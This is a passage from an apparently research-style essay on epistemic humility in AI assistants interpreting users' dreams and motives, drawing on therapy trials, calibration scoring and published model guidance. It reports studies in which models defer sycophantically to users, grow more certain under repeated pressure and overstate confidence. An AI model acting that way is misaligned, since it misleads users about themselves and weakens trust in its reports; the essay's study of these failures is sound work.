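Ruth can better evaluate the assistant's interpretation if it gives its reasons. If it tells her only that she does not want the job, she can accept or reject the claim. If it adds that it inferred this from her relief, she can reply that she was relieved that day because her sister had just come out of hospital. Both of them can then see that the assistant has lost its main reason for the interpretation.

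Clara Hill's method for working with dreams in therapy is one way for client and therapist to share the work of interpretation. They first go through the dream image by image, as the client describes each one, recalls the feelings that went with it and looks for connections with waking life. The therapist then asks what the client thinks the dream means before offering any ideas, and they build an interpretation together. Finally, they discuss what the client might want to change.

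*Working With Dreams Using the Hill Cognitive-Experiential Model* (Hill, Rochlen and colleagues, 2003) compared three kinds of dream session. Some volunteers worked with a therapist who mainly listened and helped them explore, some with a therapist who also contributed ideas, and some with a computer program. Volunteers rated the sessions with a therapist more highly, but the therapists' ideas brought no clear extra benefit. The program was much cruder than today's assistants, so its lower ratings may not apply to them. The comparison between therapists is more useful here and suggests that an assistant loses little by hearing Ruth's interpretation before offering its own.

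Inviting correction may achieve less than it seems to, because people can be reluctant to correct a program, as the users of KnowMe were. Suppose the assistant gives its best reading to 100 people in Ruth's position and asks each of them to correct it, and 51 of the readings are wrong. If a fifth of those 51 people object, about 41 still leave with a false account of themselves.

An assistant can reduce this problem by asking about a fact that would overturn its reading, instead of asking whether the reading is right. Ruth can answer "Would you take it tomorrow without an interview?" without contradicting anyone. She may not even need to notice that her answer counts against the assistant's reading.

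### Speaking as an expert

An assistant can mislead by being too modest. If Ruth asks whether her dream means that the company will reject her, "No" is a better answer than "Some people believe dreams foretell the future". An assistant can also tell her, without apologising, about research that corrects common assumptions about behaviour. *The Nature of Procrastination* (Steel, 2007) analysed 691 correlations from earlier studies and found that people were more likely to procrastinate if they were impulsive, doubted their own ability, found a task unpleasant or had to wait a long time for its reward. Neuroticism was only weakly related to procrastination.

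Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas and other fixed rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the clinicians did clearly better in only a small minority of studies. An assistant that applied a rule tested in this way could reasonably claim more authority than a confident therapist.

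Those studies concerned countable outcomes, such as whether a patient relapsed. Nobody has recorded people's reasons for closing a form in this way, so the success of tested rules doesn't support a language model's free-form guess about Ruth. Steel's results are averages over many people and cannot establish what happened on her three evenings. But if the assistant has just described the research accurately to Ruth, she may trust its guess about her just as much.

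A careful doctor tells patients which part of an explanation is established and which part is a guess about their case. The assistant does the same in the second sentence of its reply in the table. It can speak as an expert about procrastination, but it needs one of the more modest approaches when discussing Ruth's motives.

### Whether interpretations help patients

Psychotherapists have tested how much interpretation patients benefit from, but mostly for one specialised kind, the *transference interpretation*. The therapist comments on how the patient relates to the therapist, often linking this to the patient's other relationships. A therapist might tell Ruth, "You seem to expect me to be disappointed in you, as you say your father was."

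In *Transference Interpretations, Therapeutic Alliance, and Outcome in Short-term Individual Psychotherapy*, Piper, Azim and colleagues (1991) studied 64 patients who had about 20 sessions each. They rated each patient's *quality of object relations*, meaning how mature and stable the person's relationships had been over their life. Among patients with a high rating, those whose therapists devoted a larger share of their remarks to transference had a weaker working relationship with the therapist and worse results.

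Too much interpretation may do harm, but a therapist may also start to comment on the relationship because the treatment is already going badly. Separating the two possibilities required randomly assigning which patients received the interpretations.

Per Høglend and colleagues assigned 100 outpatients in Norway to a year of weekly therapy and published the first results in *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy* (2006). The same therapists treated two groups, making about one to three transference interpretations a session with 52 of the patients and none with the other 48. On average, the two groups improved by about the same amount.

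The average result did not hold for every patient. Those with a history of poorer relationships did better with transference interpretations than without them, and the advantage remained three years after treatment ended. Many clinicians had expected these patients to tolerate such interpretations least. Patients with better relationships showed no clear benefit.

Høglend's trial is much better evidence about cause and effect than the earlier study, and it suggests that a moderate amount of interpretation need not do harm. Like other outcome research, it does not show that the interpretations were true. The trial also gives reason to distrust any single rule about how much to interpret. If Ruth belongs to a group that benefits, an assistant that never interprets withholds something useful, but an assistant cannot tell from one message which group she is in.

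### Where the comparison with therapists fails

The therapists in Høglend's trial had years of training, including supervised work with patients whose progress they could follow. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about therapy, possibly more than any therapist has read, and developers have then adjusted it partly using people's judgments of its replies. But approval of a reply is poor evidence that an interpretation was right, or even that it helped the person a month later.

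The patients also came back every week, so if a remark hurt someone or missed the point, the therapist could notice at the next session and repair the damage. The trial therefore tested interpretations together with the chance to follow them up. Ruth, however, may close the conversation and never mention the subject again. Even an assistant with a memory learns only what she chooses to type, and it will not notice that she has gone quiet.

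A therapist is answerable to a patient in ways that an assistant is not. Patients can complain to a professional body or sue, and a licensed therapist can be barred from practising. A user can sue a company over what its assistant told them, but no individual examined Ruth's case, accepted her as a client and took on a professional duty towards her. Therapists also assess people before deciding whether to treat them, whereas an assistant replies to whoever writes.

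These differences weaken the case for an assistant claiming a therapist's authority, but not the case for adopting a therapist's more modest habits. An assistant needs no licence to ask for a person's own view before offering one, and asking first is safer when it cannot return to the subject next week.

### Humility, silence, hedging and deference

The objections to the four positions suggest that an assistant can seem humble without being so. *Intellectual Humility* (2017), by the philosophers Dennis Whitcomb, Heather Battaly, Jason Baehr and Daniel Howard-Snyder, defines the trait as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and *owning* them. People who own a gap in their knowledge believe that they have it, admit it when it matters, care about it and try to do something about it.

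Whitcomb and colleagues hold that a person can have both humility and a proper pride in their intellectual strengths, so humility does not require a low opinion of oneself. On their view, a person who dwells too much on limitations and too little on strengths is servile. An assistant can therefore admit that it cannot see Ruth's face and still tell her firmly that dreams do not predict employers' decisions.

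*Intellectual Virtues* (2007), by Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, instead treats intellectual humility largely as an unusually low concern for one's own status. That describes many humble people well, but a model with no concern for its status could still tell Ruth far more about her motives than it has evidence for. The account by Whitcomb and colleagues fits the problem better, although it includes feelings and motives that a language model may lack. Outsiders can judge only whether a model's behaviour takes its limits into account.

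An assistant does not pass this test just by staying silent. It may decline to interpret because it has too little evidence or because its developer fears complaints, and Ruth cannot tell which unless it gives a reason. Silence can also be worse than a hedged answer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

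The ranking does not settle when an assistant should speak, because it does not specify how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose, for illustration, that the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 0, −1 and −6 points. If a reading has probability $p$ of being right, the expected scores are

$$\text{confident: } 10p - 6, \qquad \text{hedged: } 4p - 1, \qquad \text{no answer: } 0 .$$

When a reading has a 49% chance of being right, offering it with a hedge scores about 1, silence scores 0 and stating it confidently scores about −1. A hedged reading is better than silence whenever its chance of being right is above 25%, while a confident one is best only above about 83%. But some readings do harm even when the assistant hedges them. If being tentatively wrong about whether Ruth is "someone who gives up" loses 4 points instead of 1, the hedged reading needs a 57% chance of being right before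 it is better than silence. At 49%, the assistant would do better to ask a question. The calculation also applies only to readings that can be right or wrong, which excludes readings of a dream image that has no meaning of its own.

Hedging is uninformative when it doesn't depend on the evidence. If an assistant says "maybe" both about an interpretation it is confident in and about one it has just made up, the user can't use the word to tell them apart. It is more useful for the assistant to say, "I'm going only by your relief, and frightened people feel relieved too," because the user then learns what the interpretation is based on and how it could be wrong.

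Deference is harder to recognise, because a deferential assistant gives way whenever Ruth objects, and a humble one often does too. They differ in why they give way. Suppose the assistant has told Ruth that she may not want the job, and she answers in one of two ways.

| The assistant's habit | She adds that she cried when the deadline passed, after the relief wore off | She only repeats "No, you're wrong", more angrily |
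|---|---|---|
| Humility | Becomes less confident and tells her why | Keeps roughly the same view and accepts that she disagrees |
| Silence | Has no reading to revise | Has no reading to revise |
| Empty hedging | Still says "maybe" | Still says "maybe" |
| Deference | Drops the reading | Drops the reading |
| Dogmatism | Keeps the reading | Keeps the reading |

One exchange is therefore seldom enough to show whether an assistant is humble. If it drops the reading after hearing that Ruth cried, it might be responding to the evidence or just to her displeasure. Her first "no" is evidence, as the earlier calculations showed, so a humble assistant should become a little less confident in its reading when she first objects. It has much less reason to lower its confidence again each time she repeats the objection.

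### A user who demands a straight answer

Ruth may lose patience and write, "Stop hedging. Do I want this job or not?" An assistant that replies with only more questions or another list of possibilities hasn't answered her. Her complaint is fair if the assistant has a view and won't tell her.

The assistant can give her a short answer, such as "I think you don't, but it's about fifty-fifty," which shows her which way it leans and how strongly. It should not drop the second half to satisfy her, because her impatience has not changed the evidence. This is a real risk, since the models that Fong and colleagues tested became more certain when a user kept returning to the same episode.

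Some questions can't be answered as directly as others. If Ruth demands to know what the train means, the most direct answer the assistant can honestly give is "There's no good evidence that it means anything in particular."

When she asks about the job, she may want the assistant to predict what she wants, or she may want someone to choose for her. If she says, "Just tell me whether to apply", the assistant can recommend, perhaps, that she apply if she would accept the job if it were offered without an interview, but she still has to decide whether she would.

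### A user who rejects a well-supported reading

Suppose Ruth's diary covers 12 evenings she had set aside for applications. On six of them, she talked to her father on the phone and then closed the application form. On the other six, she had no call with him and worked on the form. The assistant suggests that the calls discourage her. She replies, "My father has nothing to do with it."

The pattern is striking. If the calls had no connection with the six evenings on which she stopped, the chance of a perfect match would be

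$$\frac{1}{\binom{12}{6}} = \frac{1}{924} ,$$

or about 0.1%. But an assistant can search a diary for many patterns, including the weather, the day of the week and what she had for dinner. If it checked 100 independent patterns of this kind, it would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. It should therefore take into account how it found the pattern, and tell Ruth if it looked at a great many others.

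Say that after allowing for this and for other possible causes, the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the calls play a part. On the earlier figures for unflattering readings, Ruth would accept this one half of the time if it were right and a tenth of the time if it were wrong. After her "no", Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 69\% .$$

Her denial should make the assistant less confident in its reading, but it should still think the reading is probably right. Telling her that she must be correct would misstate its view, and treating her denial as further proof would repeat the mistake that Freud's critics complained of.

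The assistant can disagree with Ruth about her inner life and still leave the interpretation to her. It can tell her once that the evenings coincide with her calls to her father, admit that this doesn't prove the calls are to blame, and suggest that she try an application on a day when she hasn't spoken to him. After that, it should work from her account unless new evidence turns up or she asks again. Any stored note should record that she rejected the assistant's reading.

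Offering several readings works poorly in Ruth's case because it would present the pattern as only one idea among many. Speaking as an expert is worse, because general research on families cannot establish how her father affects her evenings, and the tone might make her give in without changing her mind.

### A user whose own reading appears delusional

Suppose Ruth writes that the trains in her dreams are messages from the company, and that the adverts on her phone confirm it. The principle that dreamers decide what their dreams mean is not a good guide to facts about the outside world. Ruth has authority over what she dreamed and how frightened she is, but not over whether a company can put messages into her sleep.

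Humility does not require the assistant to treat this as an open question. If it listed "the company is contacting you" beside "you've been worrying about the job", it would support a belief that could harm her. It also does not know enough to diagnose her. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence, and the assistant cannot tell from one message whether hers is fixed. Some alarming suspicions are true. Companies do track people to show them adverts, so part of what she has noticed may be real.

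Anderson and Goolishian describe taking a not-knowing stance with a man who was convinced that he had an infectious disease and was killing other people with it. Goolishian asked him how long he had had the disease. Some colleagues who were watching objected that the question reinforced the delusion, and would have preferred to ask how long he had *thought* he had it. But the man told his story at length, and his psychiatrist later reported that he was much better and that the infection no longer preoccupied him.

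The therapists reported this single case themselves, and the man already had a psychiatrist, who went on seeing him. An assistant that asked Ruth how long the company had been contacting her would take the same risk without knowing whether anyone else was looking after her. It can instead ask about her experience without accepting her explanation: "I don't think a company can send messages through dreams, but this sounds frightening. How have you been sleeping, and is there someone you trust who you could talk to today?" Here the assistant is confident about what a company can do but doesn't claim to know much about Ruth, and it can suggest that she get help without naming a condition.

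### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. In its apps, Anthropic also starts each conversation with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions for Claude that it revises far more often. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and OpenAI explains that the Spec is partly a target for future models. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the constitution. These documents are therefore better evidence of what the companies want than of how their models would respond to Ruth.

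Both companies reject silence about uncertainty as well as empty hedging. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and they count excessive caution as a real drawback. Under OpenAI's October 2025 text, models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. The text includes private information, subjective experience and what might have happened in the past among the things that can make a definite answer impossible, and most of Ruth's questions involve at least one of these. By default, models should express uncertainty in ordinary words such as "I think" and give percentages only on request.

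OpenAI also says that when a user asks for an opinion, the model should present its answer as subjective rather than as an uncertain statement of fact. For a dream about a train, "I'd read the train as the job, though that's only one way to look at it" would be better than "the train is probably the job".

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to interpretation, because a user's question often contains a premise about their own character or someone else's motives.

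On autonomy, the companies again broadly agree. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect a user's "right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost interest in a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. The model should leave the decision to the user, help by asking when the feelings began to change, and avoid treating the question as proof that the relationship is over. Under these principles, Ruth decides whether to apply, but she could still be wrong about why she hasn't.

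The constitution also warns Claude against making "too many of its own assumptions about what the user 'really' wants". The warning comes in a passage about following requests, whose main example is a user who wants code fixed. It applies at least as strongly when the assistant tells Ruth what she really wants from her career.

Anthropic's more detailed guidance on users' mental states has come in its system prompts. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which have since been replaced. Those instructions told Claude not to make negative assumptions about people's judgment or their ability to follow through, which would count against agreeing that Ruth always gives up. They also warned against reflecting a person's distress back in a way that makes it worse. If a user showed signs of mania or psychosis, Claude was to avoid reinforcing the beliefs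 involved, raise its concerns openly and perhaps suggest a professional or someone the user trusted. The same passage said that reasonable disagreement with Claude was not a sign of losing touch with reality. This is important when a user rejects an interpretation, because it stops Claude from treating the rejection as a symptom.

OpenAI's October 2025 text told models not to diagnose users or pretend to know what they were going through. Its two examples involve a user who believes that newsreaders can read their thoughts. If the user shows no distress, the model can acknowledge how striking the experience seems and ask about times when the newsreaders mentioned nothing related. If the user is distressed and wants to know why the newsreaders have chosen them, OpenAI judged that gentle questioning was no longer enough. The model should then explain that stress can produce such experiences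 and suggest talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts. If Ruth were frightened, only the second response would suit her.

OpenAI also ranks its rules by how easily a user can override them. In the October 2025 text, cues from the conversation could override the guidance on expressing uncertainty, but nothing a user wrote could override the rule against encouraging delusions. A demand for a straight answer can change how the model phrases its doubts about Ruth's motives, but it should not make the model agree that a company is sending her dreams. A demand for bluntness doesn't justify false confidence either, because only an explicit instruction can override the separate rule against misleading users.

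Assistants have less guidance on interpreting other people's motives. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company wants to buy another. The model should report what is known, offer possible reasons and mention that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI rejects both stating the motive as fact and saying only that it is hard to know. In another example, a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the model should not promise that she will. Ruth's question about her manager needs the same treatment. Under the constitution, Claude should consider the interests of people outside the conversation, but this general duty gives little help with judging someone from one side of a story. Sharma and colleagues found verdicts on absent partners and relatives in real conversations, so an example about a friend or a manager would be more useful than one about a takeover.

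Instructions about tone can also affect how much authority a reading seems to have. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The newer one included an instruction to keep caveats brief and spend most of the reply on the main answer. This need not make Claude less humble, because a useful caveat can be as short as "I'm going only by your relief." But a model that cut caveats without considering their content might drop the one Ruth needed and keep a stock disclaimer.

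The same revision removed instructions telling Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it or foster over-reliance. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, found this deletion in a leaked copy and suggested that Anthropic may have made it because the old rule ended conversations too abruptly or led people to use Claude less. There is no evidence for either explanation. Under the constitution, Claude still should not foster reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection, and Willison found that some of Claude's instructions are not in the published prompts. So the deletion does not prove that Anthropic changed its aim. It matters here because someone who returns every night for another interpretation of their inner life has more chances to accept a wrong one.

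### A legal limit in Illinois

Some readings may also be illegal to offer as a service. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions or mental states. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it produces. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

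The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It probably doesn't cover a general assistant that guesses Ruth doesn't want a job, but it would cover a company that sold the same conversation as therapy. The restriction depends mainly on whether a service amounts to therapy, so an assistant could legally claim to know much more about Ruth's mind than it does.

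## Measuring humility when no correct answer is available

Someone has to test an assistant to find out how humble it actually is, because neither a law nor a company's guidelines can establish that. On factual questions, a tester can compare how confident the assistant sounds with how often it is right. The tester can't do this for the question of why Ruth closed the form, because nobody has a verified answer. But the tester can still check, for example, whether the assistant changes its interpretation when Ruth gives it a good reason to.

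### What the Brier score needs

The usual way to score a stated probability is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. If $p$ is the stated probability of an event and $o$ is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the score is

$$(p - o)^2 ,$$

and lower is better. Suppose the assistant says there is a 70% chance that Ruth will send the application by Friday. It scores 0.09 if she sends it and 0.49 if she doesn't, and a tester averages such scores over many forecasts. An assistant cannot improve its average by exaggerating. If the true probability of an event is $q$, the expected score is

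$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q) ,$$

which is smallest when $p = q$.

A tester generally can't score a probability without knowing the outcome. If the assistant says there is a 49% chance that Ruth did not want the job, it scores about 0.26 if she didn't and about 0.24 if she did, but nobody knows which score is right. If the dream has no meaning of its own, there is no outcome against which to score "the train is the job." A tester could calculate a score only for an assistant that says 50% about every motive. That assistant would score 0.25 each time, whatever the truth, but would be useless to Ruth.

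Counting the user's "yes" as the outcome can make an overconfident assistant score well. In the earlier example, agreeable users accepted 83 of 100 readings, although only 30 were right. If an assistant claimed 83% confidence in each reading, its average score would be about 0.14 against acceptance but about 0.49 against the truth. Lower scores are better, so against the truth it would do much worse than if it had said 50% every time.

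### Calibrated numbers and confident words

Even on questions with correct answers, a model with a good calibration score can still give misleading replies. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that reports 70% confidence in its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but every reply reads "The answer is X", so users have no warning that three in ten are wrong. DeVilling attributes this to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer confident, polished answers to hesitant ones.

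DeVilling's example seems to measure the wrong confidence, so it may not support the conclusion that calibration measures the wrong thing. If calibration concerns the confidence a reply conveys, a model that flatly says "The answer is X" and is right 70% of the time is poorly calibrated, because its wording conveys near-certainty. A tester could ask a panel of readers what probability each reply suggests and use that figure as $p$. If the flat answers suggest 98%, the model's average Brier score is about 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the same answers in words that suggest 70%. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) similarly treats the confidence a model puts into words as the real test, rather than the uncertainty an observer infers from its internals.

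### Tasks with a hidden answer

A tester can also use a substitute task, a similar question whose answer the tester knows and the model does not. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had models play a game like Pictionary. Five amateur artists had 20 seconds to draw each word. Then 164 people guessed what 20 of the sketches showed, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played the game 30 times. The researchers knew the answers because the artists had told them what each sketch was meant to show, as Oppenheimer explains in the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*.

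| Player | Average right out of 20 | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became more accurate after they played, while both models' estimates became less accurate. But ChatGPT's confidence in individual guesses did help distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. When one of its right guesses was compared with one of its wrong ones, it had been more confident in the right one 76% of the time, close to the 79% for people. A tester should therefore check both whether a model is too confident overall and whether it is more confident when it is right.

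Applying these results to motives or dreams assumes that a model that overrates its guesses about sketches will overrate its guesses about Ruth to a similar degree. This may not hold, because an artist tries to make a sketch recognisable, whereas Ruth was not trying to convey anything when she closed the form, and her dream may have no intended meaning. The models' overconfidence also varied across the tasks in the study. An older ChatGPT estimated that it would predict 67.1% of American football results correctly and got 66.4% right, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 slightly underestimated its score on a trivia quiz. The researchers used different versions for different tasks, so the task may not explain all of this variation, and every model they tested is now old.

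Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, used a task much closer to Ruth's case. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour donated their private Instagram messages and completed eight questionnaires. Ten open-weight models then predicted their answers from 30 days of messages. With the more successful method of searching the messages, predictions correlated with the adolescents' answers at 0.38 for communication about mental health, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. For the other five subjects, including social support, belonging and comparison with others, correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.06.

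The models did better on questions about events that the messages recorded. A friend's kind message shows that the friend offered support, but the models often took it as evidence that the adolescent felt supported, even when the questionnaire answers indicated otherwise. They did not reliably recognise when the messages contained too little evidence for an answer. So performance on one kind of question may not carry over to another, even with the same people and messages, and a test on observable events would give little assurance about an assistant's interpretations of feelings.

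The study also shows that a score can make a model look more accurate than it is. On social comparison, the predictions scored 83% on one measure of closeness, where 100% is a perfect match, but their correlation with the adolescents' answers was −0.14. The predicted scores varied less than half as much as the real ones. A model can come close to most people's scores by predicting a score near the middle for everyone, without identifying who compares themselves with others more.

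Questionnaires are a reasonable way to check an AI's interpretation of whether someone feels supported, but they would work poorly for checking its explanation of why Ruth postponed the application, since people often misreport what influenced them.

### Benchmarks of restraint

Several recent benchmarks test whether models withhold an answer when they should. In *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), models answer multiple-choice questions about images, and sometimes the right choice is "none of the above". Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led on accuracy and the overall humility score, chose it in only about 52% of the cases where it was right. Qwen3-VL-235B was right 83% of the time when one of the other options was correct, but only 35% of the time when none was. A tester could adapt this to motives by giving an assistant three explanations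 that Ruth's message rules out and asking which is correct.

*Mind the Motions* (2025) tests something closer to interpretation. Models had to explain body language in context, and human annotators had decided whether each gesture had a distinct psychological meaning. The models found meaning where the annotators saw none far more often than they missed a meaning the annotators saw. The annotators could be wrong too, but an assistant that treated every train in a dream as significant would be making the same kind of mistake.

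The broadest of these tests is the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, which Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) introduce in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* They asked 14 models 3,000 questions about invented people and things, events after the models' training, obscure facts, and documents from which they had removed the answer. GPT-4o mini declined to answer or qualified its answer on 27.5% of the questions, the lowest share, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so on 86.1%, the highest.

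Models with high overall scores on invented things also tended to have high scores on later events and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Scores on the documents showed no clear relation to the others, though 14 models are too few to rule one out. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented things and eleventh on the documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented things and first on the documents. Results may not carry over even between types of factual question, so it would be unwise to assume they carry over to questions about Ruth's motives.

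Stated confidence was also ambiguous. Şenol and colleagues told models to report a confidence of 0 if they had given no answer. The models did so after 7% to 80% of refusals, depending on the model. Some instead reported figures such as 0.95, which may have expressed confidence in the decision not to answer. A tester who asks an assistant how sure it is about Ruth's dream could face the same problem, because "90%" might be its confidence that the train represents the job or that the reading is a sensible one to offer.

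Where a question has no single answer, a tester can compare the assistant's uncertainty with how people disagree. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) argues that methods built around right and wrong answers suit such tasks poorly, because much of the uncertainty comes from variation between people rather than from the model's mistakes. If $\theta_c$ is the share of people who choose label $c$ and $p_c$ is the share the assistant expects, one possible score is

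$$\sum_c (p_c - \theta_c)^2 .$$

When people divide 40%, 40% and 20% among three labels, an assistant that predicts this division scores 0, and one that puts 100% on the first label scores 0.56, where lower is better. This scoring rewards an assistant for knowing that people would interpret a dream differently, but it does not show which interpretation, if any, is right for Ruth.

### Tests that need no answer

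A tester can know how the assistant's reply should change when Ruth's message changes, even without knowing why she closed the form.

| What the tester does | What this can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the same message 20 times in new conversations | Confident readings that differ from one conversation to the next | A wrong reading that comes up every time |
| Changes "I was relieved" to "I was disappointed" | A reading that ignores what Ruth said | Whether the assistant gives the detail the right weight |
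| Changes "I think I'm scared" to "I think I don't want it" | A reading that copies the user's own theory | Whether her theory deserved some weight |
| Adds that she would take the job without an interview | Failure to respond to diagnostic evidence | An assistant that believes whatever it hears last |
| Adds that she had soup for lunch | Readings that shift for no reason | An assistant that never changes its reading |
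| Objects without a reason, then with one | Giving way to pressure, or ignoring reasons | Whether the original reading was right |

Repeated sampling limits how confident the assistant should sound. If it attributes Ruth's delay to fear in 11 of 20 conversations and to incompatible causes in the other nine, at most 55% of its replies can be right, so "you're clearly afraid" is overconfident. But 20 identical replies would not show that it was right, because it might give everyone the same explanation. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, used a related measure, whether a model keeps its answer when asked to reconsider. That measure has the same weakness, because a model that rarely changes its answers would seem justifiably confident even when it was wrong.

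Some published experiments change part of a message in this way. Yuan and colleagues described comparable situations in the first person and in the third, and examined 36 replies to each kind of account. Assistants built on the narrator's own theory in 13 replies to first-person accounts and seven replies to third-person ones. They replaced it with a different but equally definite theory in three first-person cases and six third-person cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that changing the narrator can affect the interpretation when the evidence is much the same.

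Fong and colleagues added a few sentences about the user's low mood or social anxiety to stories about someone else's ambiguous behaviour. Negative explanations of that behaviour rose from 30% to 39% when the user mentioned low mood, and to 34% when the user mentioned social anxiety. The increase looks like a reaction to irrelevant information, although a friend might act differently around someone who is depressed. A detail unrelated to the behaviour, such as what the user had for lunch, would make a cleaner test.

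Their results for repeated questions show why a tester should look at models separately. In conversations with no mention of mental health, the share of explanations in high-certainty wording rose from 2% to 18% for DeepSeek-V3.1 between the first and last turns and fell from 9% to 2% for Qwen3-8B, while the average across models barely changed. Most of the overall increase in certainty came from models calling an explanation likely instead of possible, and much of that shift happened as soon as the user stopped asking for a list.

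### Checking whether beliefs fit together

A tester can also ask an assistant for several probabilities and check whether they are consistent. Daniel Paleka and colleagues did this for predictions about future events in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, because someone could make money by betting against both predictions. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, but nobody can check whether the same is true of dream interpretations.

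Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule to test how models respond to evidence. They ask a model for the probability of a claim, the probability of some evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and the probability of the claim given the evidence. They then calculate what the last answer should have been from the others. Suppose an assistant says there is a 40% chance that Ruth fears failing, and that she would feel relieved with probability 0.3 if she did and 0.65 if she didn't. After hearing of her relief, its probability for fear should be

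$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.65} \approx 24\% .$$

If the assistant says 45%, its answers are inconsistent. But an assistant that swapped 0.3 and 0.65 and put the probability of fear at 59% would be consistent. The test detects errors in how an assistant reasons from its assumptions, but it doesn't check the assumptions themselves.

Atwell and colleagues also measure sycophancy without a correct answer. They compare how far a model shifts towards an opinion when the user holds it with how far it shifts when an unnamed third person does. A larger shift when the user holds the opinion suggests that the model is pleasing the user and not just learning from the opinion. This comparison suits their tasks, such as forecasting how a conversation will end or judging whether an action is moral, because the user has no special knowledge.

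The test works less well for Ruth's feelings. If she says she was bored, the assistant should give this more weight than a stranger's opinion that she was bored, because she has special authority on her own feelings. A tester could mistake this deference for sycophancy. The tester could avoid the problem by using claims on which Ruth has no such authority, such as whether her manager bears a grudge.

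### Objections with and without reasons

An assistant that resists a user's objections may be judging the evidence well or ignoring everything the user says. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted a conflicting answer to a factual question when it came from the user and when it came from an apparently trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the questions, the model's original answer was wrong and the suggested one was right.

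| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test that used only the user's claims would make Opus 5 look much better, but Opus 5 also rejected most of the well-supported answers, including many that would have corrected its mistakes. Instructions intended to reduce sycophancy made models less likely to accept claims from trustworthy sources as well as from the user. Among the leading models, these two effects were closely correlated (0.87).

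Shapira and colleagues also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The models followed the user's false belief about as often in both cases, so seeking the user's approval may not be the main cause. The researchers argue that factual sycophancy is largely a failure to weigh claims by how well supported they are.

A test for readings therefore needs at least two versions of the same objection, such as "No, you're wrong" on its own and "No, you're wrong" with the added news that Ruth cried once the relief had worn off. The assistant should revise its reading more in response to the second version, and very little when the tester only repeats the first.

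### The lineup test

These tests examine how an assistant responds to changes, but a reading can respond to changes and still fit almost anyone. A *lineup test* checks for this. Suppose 40 users each describe a dream, and the assistant writes a reading for each of them. Before users see their own reading, the tester shows each of them four in random order, their own and three written for other people, and asks which is theirs. If the readings are too general to tell apart, users can only guess. The expected number of correct choices and its standard deviation are then

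$$40 \times \frac{1}{4} = 10 , \qquad \sqrt{40 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{4}} \approx 2.7 .$$

If 18 of the 40 users choose correctly, this would be strong evidence that the readings are specific to the people they describe, because guessing would give 18 or more correct choices only about once in 200 such tests. If the users who didn't recognise their reading guessed, then about 11 recognised theirs and about seven of the other 29 guessed correctly, so the result would not mean that most users recognised their own reading.

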